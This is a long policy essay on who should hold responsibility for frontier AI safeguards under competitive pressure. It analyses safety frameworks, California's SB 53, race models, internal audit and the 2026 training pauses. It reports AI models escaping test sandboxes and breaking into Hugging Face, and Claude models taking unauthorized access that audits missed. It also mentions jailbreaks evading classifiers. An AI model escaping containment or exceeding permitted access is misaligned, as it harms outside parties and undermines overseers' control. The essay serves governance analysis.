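# Who should hold responsibility for AI safeguards when developers compete under commercial pressure

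## What responsibility for safeguards consists of

AI safeguards are the measures that keep an AI system from causing harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use them, limit who gets access, contain them during tests and secure the files that hold them. The companies that build the most capable systems design these measures, pay for them and mostly decide whether they are good enough. These companies also compete for customers and capital, and safeguards usually take money or time. Proposals for who else should help decide whether safeguards are good enough range from stronger company boards to outside auditors, insurers and government regulators.

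### Safeguards, frontier developers and safety frameworks

A developer might train a chatbot with extensive knowledge of biology to refuse requests for help with a weapon, but some users may find wordings that get past the refusal (a "jailbreak"). The developer can then add a classifier, a second model that checks each request and answer and blocks dangerous ones in real time. An October 2024 plan on the policy page of Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, includes real-time classifiers as one of four layers. The others are access controls, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a rapid-response procedure for jailbreaks that get past the other layers.

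Containment guards against unintended behavior by the model itself. Developers test a model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with little or no internet access, so that any harmful effects stay inside. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's account of its own practice, places sandboxing at the research stage and adds close monitoring once staff begin to use a model internally.

Responsibility for safeguards also includes security. A model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it operates, are stored in files, and anyone who steals a copy can run the model without the developer's filters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, multi-party approval and detailed access logs among the protections for unreleased weights.

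These safeguards cost money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent, capacity the company could otherwise sell or use for training.

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of these companies, covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. It counts a company as a developer if it trains such a system from scratch or significantly extends what one can do, but not if it only builds products on someone else's model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses proxies that are easier to measure. According to the vendor Secure Privacy, the law applies above a certain amount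 of training computation, and its heavier duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would exempt a very capable company with low revenue.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one triggers. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls the contents "if-then commitments" and compares them to a minimum viable product, a first version that a company tries out and keeps revising. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies.

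OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how the mechanism works, though Constantin reports that the company began rewriting it in August 2026. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in biology if it can give a novice with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At "Critical", safeguards must also be in place during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has worked out what safeguards would suffice. For every safeguard, staff choose a way to measure how well it works and a threshold it has to reach. This measurement is separate from the test of what the model can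 do.

The promise is narrower than it may sound, because someone at the company has to judge what "sufficiently" means and the company can rewrite the document. Anthropic's current version, as Williams and Freund describe it, commits the company to some safeguards whatever its competitors do. It also recommends a more demanding list for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to meeting alone. The threshold for harm can also be very high. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53 uses a much lower threshold for catastrophic risk, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) gives as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

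SB 53 now also legally requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish such a framework, according to the bill summary hosted by CalMatters. The state prescribes the topics it must cover, but the developers still set most of the standards.

### Three senses of "responsible"

An engineer whose job is to keep a classifier working is responsible for it in the sense of having a duty to act. The chief executive is responsible in the sense of having to answer for the result. If the classifier fails, directors, legislators and reporters will want an explanation, and the chief executive may lose their job. The company is responsible in a third sense if a court can make it pay for the harm. These responsibilities often fall to different parties, and someone who calls a company "responsible for safety" may mean any of them.

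OpenAI's documents assign different senses of responsibility to different parties. Under the Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders has the duty to assess the safeguards for each major release. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. A board committee can demand reports about that decision, so the decision-maker is answerable to it. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy California and European Union rules, assigns legal compliance to two corporate entities, one for each jurisdiction. The directors of the Irish entity oversee the risks for EU purposes.

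Legal compliance is separate from liability for harm. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a company that fails to comply with SB 53. But a developer could file every document on time and still release a model that hurts people. The victims would have to rely on general law, such as negligence. Brundage and colleagues describe the standard of care for deploying frontier AI as unsettled, so the outcome of such a case would be hard to predict.

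### Five powers

A duty is worth little to someone who lacks the means to carry it out. Responsibility for safeguards comes down to five powers:

- setting the standard, which means deciding what counts as safe enough;
- applying the safeguards, which means building and running them;
- checking whether they meet the standard;
- stopping a release or a training run;
- paying for harm, whether through damages, penalties or insurance claims.

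With cars, different groups already hold these powers. Governments write the crash standards, manufacturers build to them, inspectors check the brakes, regulators can order a recall, and insurers pay much of the cost of crashes.

At a frontier developer, the powers are less separate, but different groups still hold them. OpenAI's advisory group checks safeguards and recommends for or against release. It cannot block a release, because the framework explicitly gives it no ability to "filibuster" and allows leadership to decide without it. The board may reverse leadership's decision.

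California's law divides the powers differently again. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), developers covered by the law must publish a framework, post a report before offering a new model to third parties, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The state gets more information than before and can penalize violations, but these duties don't let it block a launch. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants regulators to be able to block both commercial releases and internal training when they judge the risk unacceptable.

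### The release-day case

An invented case shows what these divisions mean in practice. All the figures in it are made up.

On a Monday, the safety team at a frontier developer gets the last test result for a new model. The company plans to release the model on Friday, and a rival launches its own the following Monday. Earlier evaluations showed that the model can give a novice real help toward a known biological weapon, so the company's safety framework forbids release without safeguards that meet a set standard. One of these safeguards is a classifier, and no more than 1 in 100 expert attempts to get around it may succeed. In testing, 40 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, four times the limit. Most of the 40 relied on the same weakness, and the engineers think they can retrain the classifier and repeat the test in three weeks, though they aren't certain.

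A three-week delay would put the company 18 days behind its rival instead of three days ahead. The sales department expects the model to bring in $50 million a week, so the company would forgo $150 million at first, though part of that revenue would arrive later. The lasting cost is harder to estimate. Some large customers will sign annual contracts with the rival in the meantime, and the company is halfway through raising money from investors who have seen the launch date. Outside this example, Mathur reports that Amodei called a six-week postponement substantial in an industry where leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him on "costly delays."

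About 30 people know the result: the safety team, the engineers who would do the repair, the head of product and the chief executive. The board next meets in a month. An outside evaluator tested an earlier version of the model and has finished its work. No regulator, insurer or customer has heard anything.

The chief executive can block the release. The company's advisory group, like OpenAI's, can recommend against it, and the board could overrule a decision to go ahead if a director heard about it before Friday. Anyone else who objects can only raise a concern internally or resign.

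Between a full release and waiting, the company could offer the model to vetted customers first, or block nearly all biology questions for three weeks, which would annoy many students. The chief executive might argue that monitoring after release will catch people who get past the classifier before they achieve anything, and OpenAI's framework accepts such monitoring as part of a safety argument. The chief executive might instead argue that holding back protects nobody because the rival's model will be no safer.

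OpenAI allows that last argument under certain conditions. The company may lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the other developer. A company could hardly confirm such facts about a rival a week before the rival's launch.

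Some of these arguments may be right. Forty successes by skilled testers don't amount to 40 real attacks, and a 1 percent limit is itself an estimate. But the person weighing the arguments also has a stake in the launch. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest and mention internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. How often competition distorts such judgments is an empirical question.

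### Who could hold which power

Other people could hold a share of the decision. The table marks the powers each would have in principle, with management included for comparison.

| Holder | Set the standard | Apply safeguards | Check them | Stop a release | Pay for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and management | yes | yes | yes | yes | through the company |
| Safety team | partly | yes | yes | no | no |
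| Board, trust or non-profit owner | yes | no | partly | yes | partly |
| Outside evaluator | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Auditor | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Licensed verifier | partly | no | yes | partly | no |
| Insurer | partly | no | partly | partly | yes |
| Government regulator | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Industry body | yes | no | partly | no | no |

An evaluator tests models or investigates incidents, while an auditor checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard. A licensed verifier, or independent verification organization, is a private body that a government approves to certify AI systems. It can hold up a release only where the law or customers require the certificate. An insurer can refuse cover, which stops a company that is unwilling to operate without it. A regulator can stop a company only if a legislature has granted it that power. Nobody outside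 the company applies safeguards, because doing so requires control of the model and the computers it runs on. Outside parties that hold responsibility for safeguards therefore have to work by changing what the developer does.

### Four tests for a holder

The first test is knowledge. In the release-day case, a useful holder would have to learn about the 40 successes before Friday and understand what they meant. Published information will rarely be enough. Brundage and colleagues point out that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, so a holder needs both access and technical staff.

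Whoever holds responsibility also needs independence, the freedom to reach an unwelcome conclusion without losing a job, a contract or a reappointment. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its advisory group for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. The members therefore depend on the people whose plans they may have to oppose, though this doesn't show that they soften their advice. Knowledge and independence are often hard to combine, because the people closest to the test results usually work for the company.

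Whoever has the power to stop a release must be able to use it before the release happens. A court that awards damages two years later may influence how companies behave in future, but it cannot stop a model from being released this Friday. A board that can reverse any decision but does not meet for another month is not much better placed, unless someone contacts the directors before then.

The last test is whether the responsible party is exposed to the consequences of both kinds of mistake, delaying a safe product and releasing a dangerous one. A chief executive feels the effects of an unnecessary delay within weeks, while the harm from a bad release may fall on strangers, much later or never. A regulator with a veto has roughly the opposite problem, because people would blame it for a disaster it had allowed but hardly anyone would blame it for delaying a useful product by three weeks.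 An evaluator on a fixed fee has little at stake either way except its reputation.

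## Whether competition wears safeguards down

In the release-day case, even a careful chief executive could be tempted to launch on Friday. The argument that competition wears safeguards down doesn't depend on reckless people, only on ordinary incentives. It has four premises:

1. Safeguards cost time or money.
2. Customers cannot see how good a company's safeguards are.
3. Most of the harm from weak safeguards falls on people outside the company.
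4. The people who decide inside the company answer for its commercial results.

Suppose all four are true. A company that spends less on safeguards reaches the market sooner or keeps more of its revenue. Few customers notice, strangers bear most of the damage if something goes wrong, and the managers who approved the saving get credit for good quarterly results. A more careful rival then has to accept lower returns or spend less on safeguards too.

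### Testing the premises

There is good evidence that safeguards are expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from tightening security where the company trains and tests models. OpenAI says monitoring adds 20 percent to the inference compute it monitors, meaning the computing power that runs those models. If monitoring covered a quarter of all inference, total inference compute would rise by 5 percent. The company has not disclosed the share, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and it doesn't plan to bill customers for the cost. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about a model with strong hacking abilities, warns that the company's checks will sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to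 cybersecurity.

But some safeguards are much cheaper. Anthropic reports that it implemented its ASL-3 protections, which are aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, "at reasonable costs". Securing a model's weights also protects the company's most valuable property, so even a company with no interest in public safety would pay for some security. Competitive pressure should therefore be strongest on safeguards that delay a launch, use a lot of computing power or annoy customers.

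Business customers are the best counterexample to the claim that buyers can't judge safeguards. A bank that wants an AI agent to handle its files can demand test results and contract terms, and it can choose another supplier. But the bank mostly needs to know that the agent won't leak or delete the bank's data. It has much less reason to ask whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen.

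Even a buyer who did ask would struggle to judge the answer. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, against 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but a buyer can't tell how hard the tests were or compare the figure with a rival's from different tests. The developer may not know how safe its model is either. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe (behavior that departs from what the developers intended). Reputation gives a company good reason to avoid failures that make the news, but much less reason to pay for protection whose absence nobody has noticed yet.

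When safeguards fail, the harm often reaches people who never bought the product. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, Fortune (2026) reports. In principle, liability could correct this, because a developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would weigh strangers' losses as its own.

To win damages, victims would have to trace the harm to a particular model and prove their case under an unsettled standard of care. A company also can't pay more than it owns. That limit matters less than it once did, since Anthropic has announced a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, so it would have a great deal to lose in court. But a valuation isn't cash, and much of it could disappear in the same disaster that led to the claims. Liability should therefore deter a $1 billion accident better than a catastrophe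 costing hundreds of billions.

Founders who control their companies can choose to earn less. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that getting AI safety right matters more "than any company's momentum", The Next Web reports. But such founders still need outsiders' money. According to the same article, OpenAI doesn't expect a profit until at least 2030, and both it and Anthropic are heading for stock market listings.

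A founder may also want to keep up with competitors for reasons of conscience. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful developers paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This may be true, but a founder who believes it will often pick the same launch date as one who only wants revenue.

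All four premises hold in a weaker form. Competition is likely to do little damage to safeguards that protect paying customers, and much more to expensive ones that protect third parties from rare disasters.

### A game with two developers

A simple game shows why two developers may both cut safeguards even though both would prefer that neither did. Each decides without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are invented and represent everything each developer cares about, including revenue and safety.

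| | Rival keeps safeguards | Rival cuts safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer keeps safeguards** | 4 each | developer 2, rival 5 |
| **Developer cuts safeguards** | developer 5, rival 2 | 3 each |

If the rival keeps its safeguards, the developer gets 5 by cutting its own and 4 by keeping them. If the rival cuts, the developer gets 3 by cutting and 2 by keeping. Cutting is better by 1 either way. The rival reasons identically, so both cut and end up with 3, when they could have had 4 if both had kept their safeguards. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

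A penalty for cutting safeguards can reverse the result if the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty, exceeds 1. At 1.2, for example, cutting safeguards yields 3.8 against a careful rival and 1.8 against a careless one, while keeping them still yields 4 and 2, so both developers keep them.

If an overseer detects only a quarter of the cuts, the penalty has to be above 4, which is more than a developer earns when neither cuts safeguards. If the overseer detects 10 percent, it has to be above 10. In the release-day case, if the company gained $150 million by launching on time and had a 25 percent chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be above $600 million. Doubling the chance of detection would halve that figure, so better checking can substitute for heavier penalties.

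Developers also compete again at the next launch. Suppose each keeps its safeguards until the other cuts, and then cuts forever. A developer that cuts today gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, because it gets 3 where it would have had 4. If it values each round half as much as the one before, the later losses add up to ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, or 1, which cancels the gain. If it cares more about the future than that, it does better to keep its safeguards. This deters cutting only if each developer can see what the other has done and both expect the contest to continue. A developer that thinks the next model may settle the race has little reason to care about later rounds.

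### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that ends when one of several competing teams builds the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its progress equals its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the most progress wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

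A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

The outcome depends on what the teams know. If none of them knows any team's skill, including its own, the model has a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Giving up a little safety raises a team's chance of winning at a rate of 1/μ, and winning is worth *e* × *s* more than losing to an equally careful rival. It also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is 1/*n* of the time with *n* teams. The gain and the added risk balance when *e* × *s*/μ = 1/*n*, so the safety level is μ/(*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1.

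With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Five such teams would each choose 0.2, raising the chance of disaster to 80 percent. Either halving the enmity between two teams or doubling μ brings them back to full precautions. Doubling μ works because skill then matters more, relative to skimping on safety, in deciding who wins.

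*Racing to the Precipice* finds, unexpectedly, that the danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities. Under full enmity, a team that knows it is behind would take any risk to avoid losing, so it drops its precautions entirely. The leader can then take only as many precautions as its lead allows. With two teams and μ = 1, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 percent.

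These figures are not forecasts, because the model assumes one finish line and one winner, while today's frontier developers sell competing products and overtake one another every few months. The model is more useful for showing that teams can drop precautions when the lead is narrow and they strongly dislike losing, even if they all want to avoid the disaster.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, accept that competition can lead companies to underinvest in safety, but argue that companies can escape the trap. They name five things that make cooperation more likely:

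- each developer trusts that the others will cooperate (high trust);
- everyone gains a lot when all are careful (shared upside);
- a developer loses little by being careful alone (low exposure);
- a developer gains little by cutting corners alone (low advantage);
- everyone loses a lot when all cut corners (shared downside).

In the two-developer game, suppose customers or regulators react badly enough that a developer who cuts safeguards alone gets 3.5 instead of 5. A developer now does better to keep its safeguards if its rival does (4 against 3.5), though it still does better to cut them if its rival cuts. It should therefore keep them if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If a developer who keeps safeguards alone also gets 2.5 instead of 2, a likelihood of just over one half is enough.

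Askell and colleagues therefore recommend correcting mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that developers' interests conflict more than they do. This is promising where the belief is in fact mistaken. It also suggests that news that a rival's model is nearly as good as a company's own tightens the race, while proof that the rival has kept its safeguards makes it safer for the company to keep its own. A company can more easily learn how good a rival's model is, because anyone can try the model once it is on sale.

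A later paper, *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues, 2020), modeled a population of developers that copy the most successful strategy, and varied how long it takes to win the race. When victory was close, developers that ignored precautions won, and society was worse off. When it was far off, more risk-taking benefited society under some conditions, so strict rules applied in all cases would have done harm. The case for intervention therefore depends partly on how soon developers believe the race will be won.

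### What developers have changed in their safety frameworks

Written safety frameworks offer some of the best evidence about real companies, because both old and new versions are public. Anthropic made the most prominent change. Its original 2023 policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic dropped that unconditional pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

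Anthropic gave several reasons. Its policy describes a collective action problem in which the overall risk depends on every developer, and a pause by one could leave the world less safe. The policy says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

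Anthropic's announcement puts more weight on other difficulties. The company had expected its capability thresholds to give clear answers, but its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and passing doesn't prove that they are dangerous. Longer studies are so slow that stronger models are out before the results arrive. The political climate had also turned against regulation. And some future safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organization RAND says that its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, is "currently not possible".

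The last reason is sound but incomplete, and it doesn't rule out competition as a cause. A company with no rivals could wait until an impossible safeguard became possible. Anthropic changed the rule because it expected others to continue while it waited.

An appendix to the policy still commits Anthropic to delaying development or release as needed in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, and the commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has to match them. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation that worried Armstrong and colleagues most. Version 3.4 of the policy, dated July 2026, retains the appendix.

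Anthropic promises some protections whatever its rivals do. These include classifiers at least as robust as its first generation for models that could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons. The failed classifier in the release-day case could therefore breach the new policy too, if it was less robust than that first generation.

The same document's changelog records smaller changes in earlier versions. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between comprehensive risk assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led teams to favor frequency over thoroughness. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered threats from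 sophisticated insiders. It argued that the biological threat came more from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards than from theft of the model.

Each change has a plausible technical reason, and each also made the policy easier to comply with. Karnofsky offers the most charitable general explanation, which is that early commitments are first versions to revise. He argues that critics would do better to ask how often companies update them and whether they resolve the open questions they list. Anthropic does fairly well by that standard. Version 3.0 also added public risk reports every three to six months and outside review in some circumstances. But frequent revision can hide a gradual decline, so the direction of the changes matters too. The policy became weaker on whether Anthropic must stop when its safeguards are inadequate.

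In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a clause that lets it lower its requirements if a less careful rival releases a comparably dangerous system. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". Fortune (2025) reports criticism of it, including from Max Tegmark, president of the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

The clause can't by itself make two developers keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. If both adopted it, each could lower its safeguards only to a level above the other's, so the one with weaker safeguards couldn't lower them at all. But a third developer with weak safeguards and no such rule could lead both to lower theirs to just above its own level. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase limits this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.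 OpenAI also considers rivals in ordinary decisions. When its advisory group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, the evidence includes the baseline risk from other companies' models.

OpenAI did not need the clause for Astra. *Path to Astra* reports that the company approved the model on the usual ground that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. The clause shows only what OpenAI has reserved the right to do, so it is weaker evidence than an actual reduction in safeguards would be.

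### Shorter testing

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had in some cases cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The Decoder's article on the new framework that month also mentions reports that safety reviews had become significantly shorter since GPT-4. These reports are more direct evidence of conduct than a policy change is, because they concern work the company did.

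Still, a shorter test can be as good as a longer one. OpenAI says in its framework that it now releases improved models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and so relies on automated tests with occasional "deep dives" by experts. Automated tests can cover in hours what once took people weeks, and a small update may not need every test repeated. But OpenAI's explanation also supports the critics' point, because the pace of releases now partly determines how the company tests. Whether the tests got worse depends on what they missed, and outsiders rarely find that out unless something goes wrong after release.

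### The training pauses of 2026

The strongest evidence that companies will protect safeguards at a commercial cost is that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer of 2026.

Right after the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28, according to *Path to Astra*. The company said it took these steps to harden its research systems, extend its monitoring and gather stronger evidence that its models behaved as intended.

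Anthropic's account came two weeks after OpenAI's. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated August 31, covers three cases of unauthorized access by Claude models, which Anthropic had reported on July 30, and a separate incident during testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after these incidents. The company said it needed the time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Gizmodo adds that Anthropic also paused external evaluations, and did not say when they would resume, and briefly stopped internal tests.

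The pauses set the companies back somewhat, but they were limited. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and, as The Next Web reports, still expected to release new models soon, with the delay affecting later ones. Two weeks is short compared with the few months that often separate leading US companies. Both companies also slowed down at roughly the same time, so each risked losing less ground to the other. Their accounts give no sign that they coordinated this.

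The companies acted on foresight in some decisions and only after public failures in others. OpenAI's two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident, and its own description suggests that it had not foreseen the problem. Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or test that used tools. It extended the coverage afterward.

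The slowdown of Astra is better evidence of foresight. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident. In early August, OpenAI staff concluded from internal evaluations that they could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. The company published this finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It promised to slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A written rule and an internal test led to a delay before the model had harmed anyone, although the breach a few weeks earlier had probably made everyone more attentive.

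OpenAI also had sole discretion over when its strictest rule applied and when it had satisfied that rule. Its framework calls for a halt at "Critical", but the company let some work on Astra continue under stricter controls while it was unsure whether the model had crossed that threshold. On September 1, it announced in a single post that Astra had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The company may have worked carefully during the intervening 25 days. OpenAI later shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

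Anthropic's record is mixed in a different way. Gizmodo reports that the company began moving staff to security, reliability and privacy in early April, months before the July disclosures. About 150 product engineers moved, and Axios reports that product teams stopped developing new features. Around the same time, Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model publicly because of cybersecurity concerns. With these decisions, Anthropic gave up commercial work before any of the summer's incidents had become public.

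Anthropic's training pause came after the incidents. In mid-August, according to The Next Web, the company was still arguing that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Two weeks later it revealed that it had slowed some work. The statements may be consistent, since the pause covered only part of its training. But outsiders who relied on the first statement would have had little idea that Anthropic had found reason to stop anything.

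A pause after a public failure is consistent with the argument that competition wears safeguards down. In the two-developer game, a developer keeps its safeguards if the expected penalty for cutting them is high enough, and an incident raises that penalty because reporters, customers and officials start watching the developer. That pressure may fade as they lose interest. The Next Web reports that Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but told Axios that how long it lasted and how robust it was would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

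Technical limits also prevent even well-intentioned developers from foreseeing some problems. Anthropic has since added tests for the behavior its earlier audits missed. One is a misconfigured hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted limits, which gives the model a reason to go outside them. The company warns that the most worrying behavior is still hard to find before release, and that some of the necessary monitoring gets harder as models improve.

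## Safety teams inside the company

A developer's own staff usually learn about a model's faults first, because they run the tests, read the logs and know which results were unexpected. But the company whose launch they may need to delay also decides what they can see, what they can spend and whether they keep their jobs.

### Building, checking and auditing

People use "safety team" for groups with different jobs. In the release-day case, one group of engineers built the classifier and would have to repair it. Another group tested it and reported the failure. A company might also employ internal auditors to check whether the test was sound, whether anyone had ignored earlier results and whether the board had heard about this one.

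Many listed companies, especially in finance, divide this work according to the Three Lines Model, formerly called the three lines of defense. Schuett (2023) bases his argument on this model in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The examples from AI companies in the table are illustrative.

| Line | Job | Example at a frontier developer | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Provides the product and manages its risks | Engineers who train models and build classifiers | Management |
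| Second | Supplies expertise, monitors the first line and challenges it | Staff who test for dangerous capabilities, or an advisory group like OpenAI's | Management |
| Third | Gives an independent view of whether the company manages its risks well | Internal audit | Board of directors |

Under the model, the first line keeps ultimate responsibility for managing risk. A product manager who hears that the classifier is weak can't pass the problem to the safety team and carry on with the launch.

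An internal auditor reports to the board and examines how the company handles risk, so not every check by employees counts as internal audit. A staff researcher whose job is to attack the company's models belongs to the second line, because she reports to management and tests models. The auditor's work includes checking whether anyone acts on her findings.

### The case for internal audit

Schuett argues that frontier AI is hard to assess because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and stay unnoticed. A developer also can't easily prevent harm once people are using a model, so it depends heavily on its own procedures for finding and handling risks. Those procedures may not work, and directors who hear only from management may never find out. Auditors who have inside access and report directly to the board could find the failures and give directors a more accurate picture. Schuett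 suggests they could also be a contact point for whistleblowers.

Suppose a safety team tests every model against the same list of jailbreaks. The results would look good for years while users found new methods. An internal auditor could find this problem without inventing a better attack, by asking when the team last updated the list and whose job it was.

The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that associate it with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may also be more likely to hire good auditors. He seems to be the first to study its benefits and limits at frontier AI developers. The only earlier study he found that mentioned internal audit at these companies was a survey on safety practices, in which 86 percent of 51 experts favored it. Their support doesn't show that internal audit would catch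 problems.

Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on people who can recognize a bad practice. The last point matters a great deal in AI, where few people have the technical knowledge and the companies building the models want to hire most of them.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three things auditors could examine. The first is the model itself, for example whether its classifiers block what they should. The second is the systems around it, such as access controls, logs and the security of the weights. The third is governance, meaning who approves a release and who can override an objection. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about danger, but they need scarce specialists, are the most likely to delay a launch, and go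 out of date quickly as attackers find new jailbreaks. Governance audits cost less and stay useful for longer, because a company's rules for making decisions change much more slowly.

Any auditor would find it hard to keep up with model releases. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major releases come about 110 days apart, so roughly three would pass between yearly audits. More frequent audits would stay relevant but take up more of the safety team's time, which is already short before a launch. The paper also considers continuous auditing and rapid reviews when something unusual happens.

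Staffing involves a trade-off between secrecy and independence. Employees are less likely than an outside firm to leak secrets, but more likely to worry about pleasing the chief executive. Gomez and colleagues lean toward a mixed arrangement, in which a chief audit executive on staff brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risk, and to have the results reported to the board or a similar body. It doesn't specify who should do the assessing. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence in 2025 that anyone was checking whether developers complied with their own safety frameworks. They also noted that outside evaluations mostly missed the risks of models that companies were using internally before release. Seven months later, OpenAI's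 agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face.

### What insiders know and what management controls

The main argument for giving insiders responsibility is that they can act sooner than outsiders. Decisions on safeguards depend on details that can change from one day to the next. Employees see those details as they work and can fix the problems they find, while outsiders have to know what to ask for and then wait for it.

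This argument shows that a company should listen to its safety staff, but the company may not. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that quick testing was necessary to keep the releases on schedule. The lawmakers relied on The New York Times for this account, and they complained that OpenAI had omitted the warnings from its reply to an earlier letter.

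In late October, OpenAI reported that it had replayed the breach with its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. Because the monitors were built after the breach, they would naturally do well on it, so the replay doesn't prove that they would have caught it in July. But if the reporting is right, two employees identified the weakness in time and were told that it was being left alone because of the release schedule.

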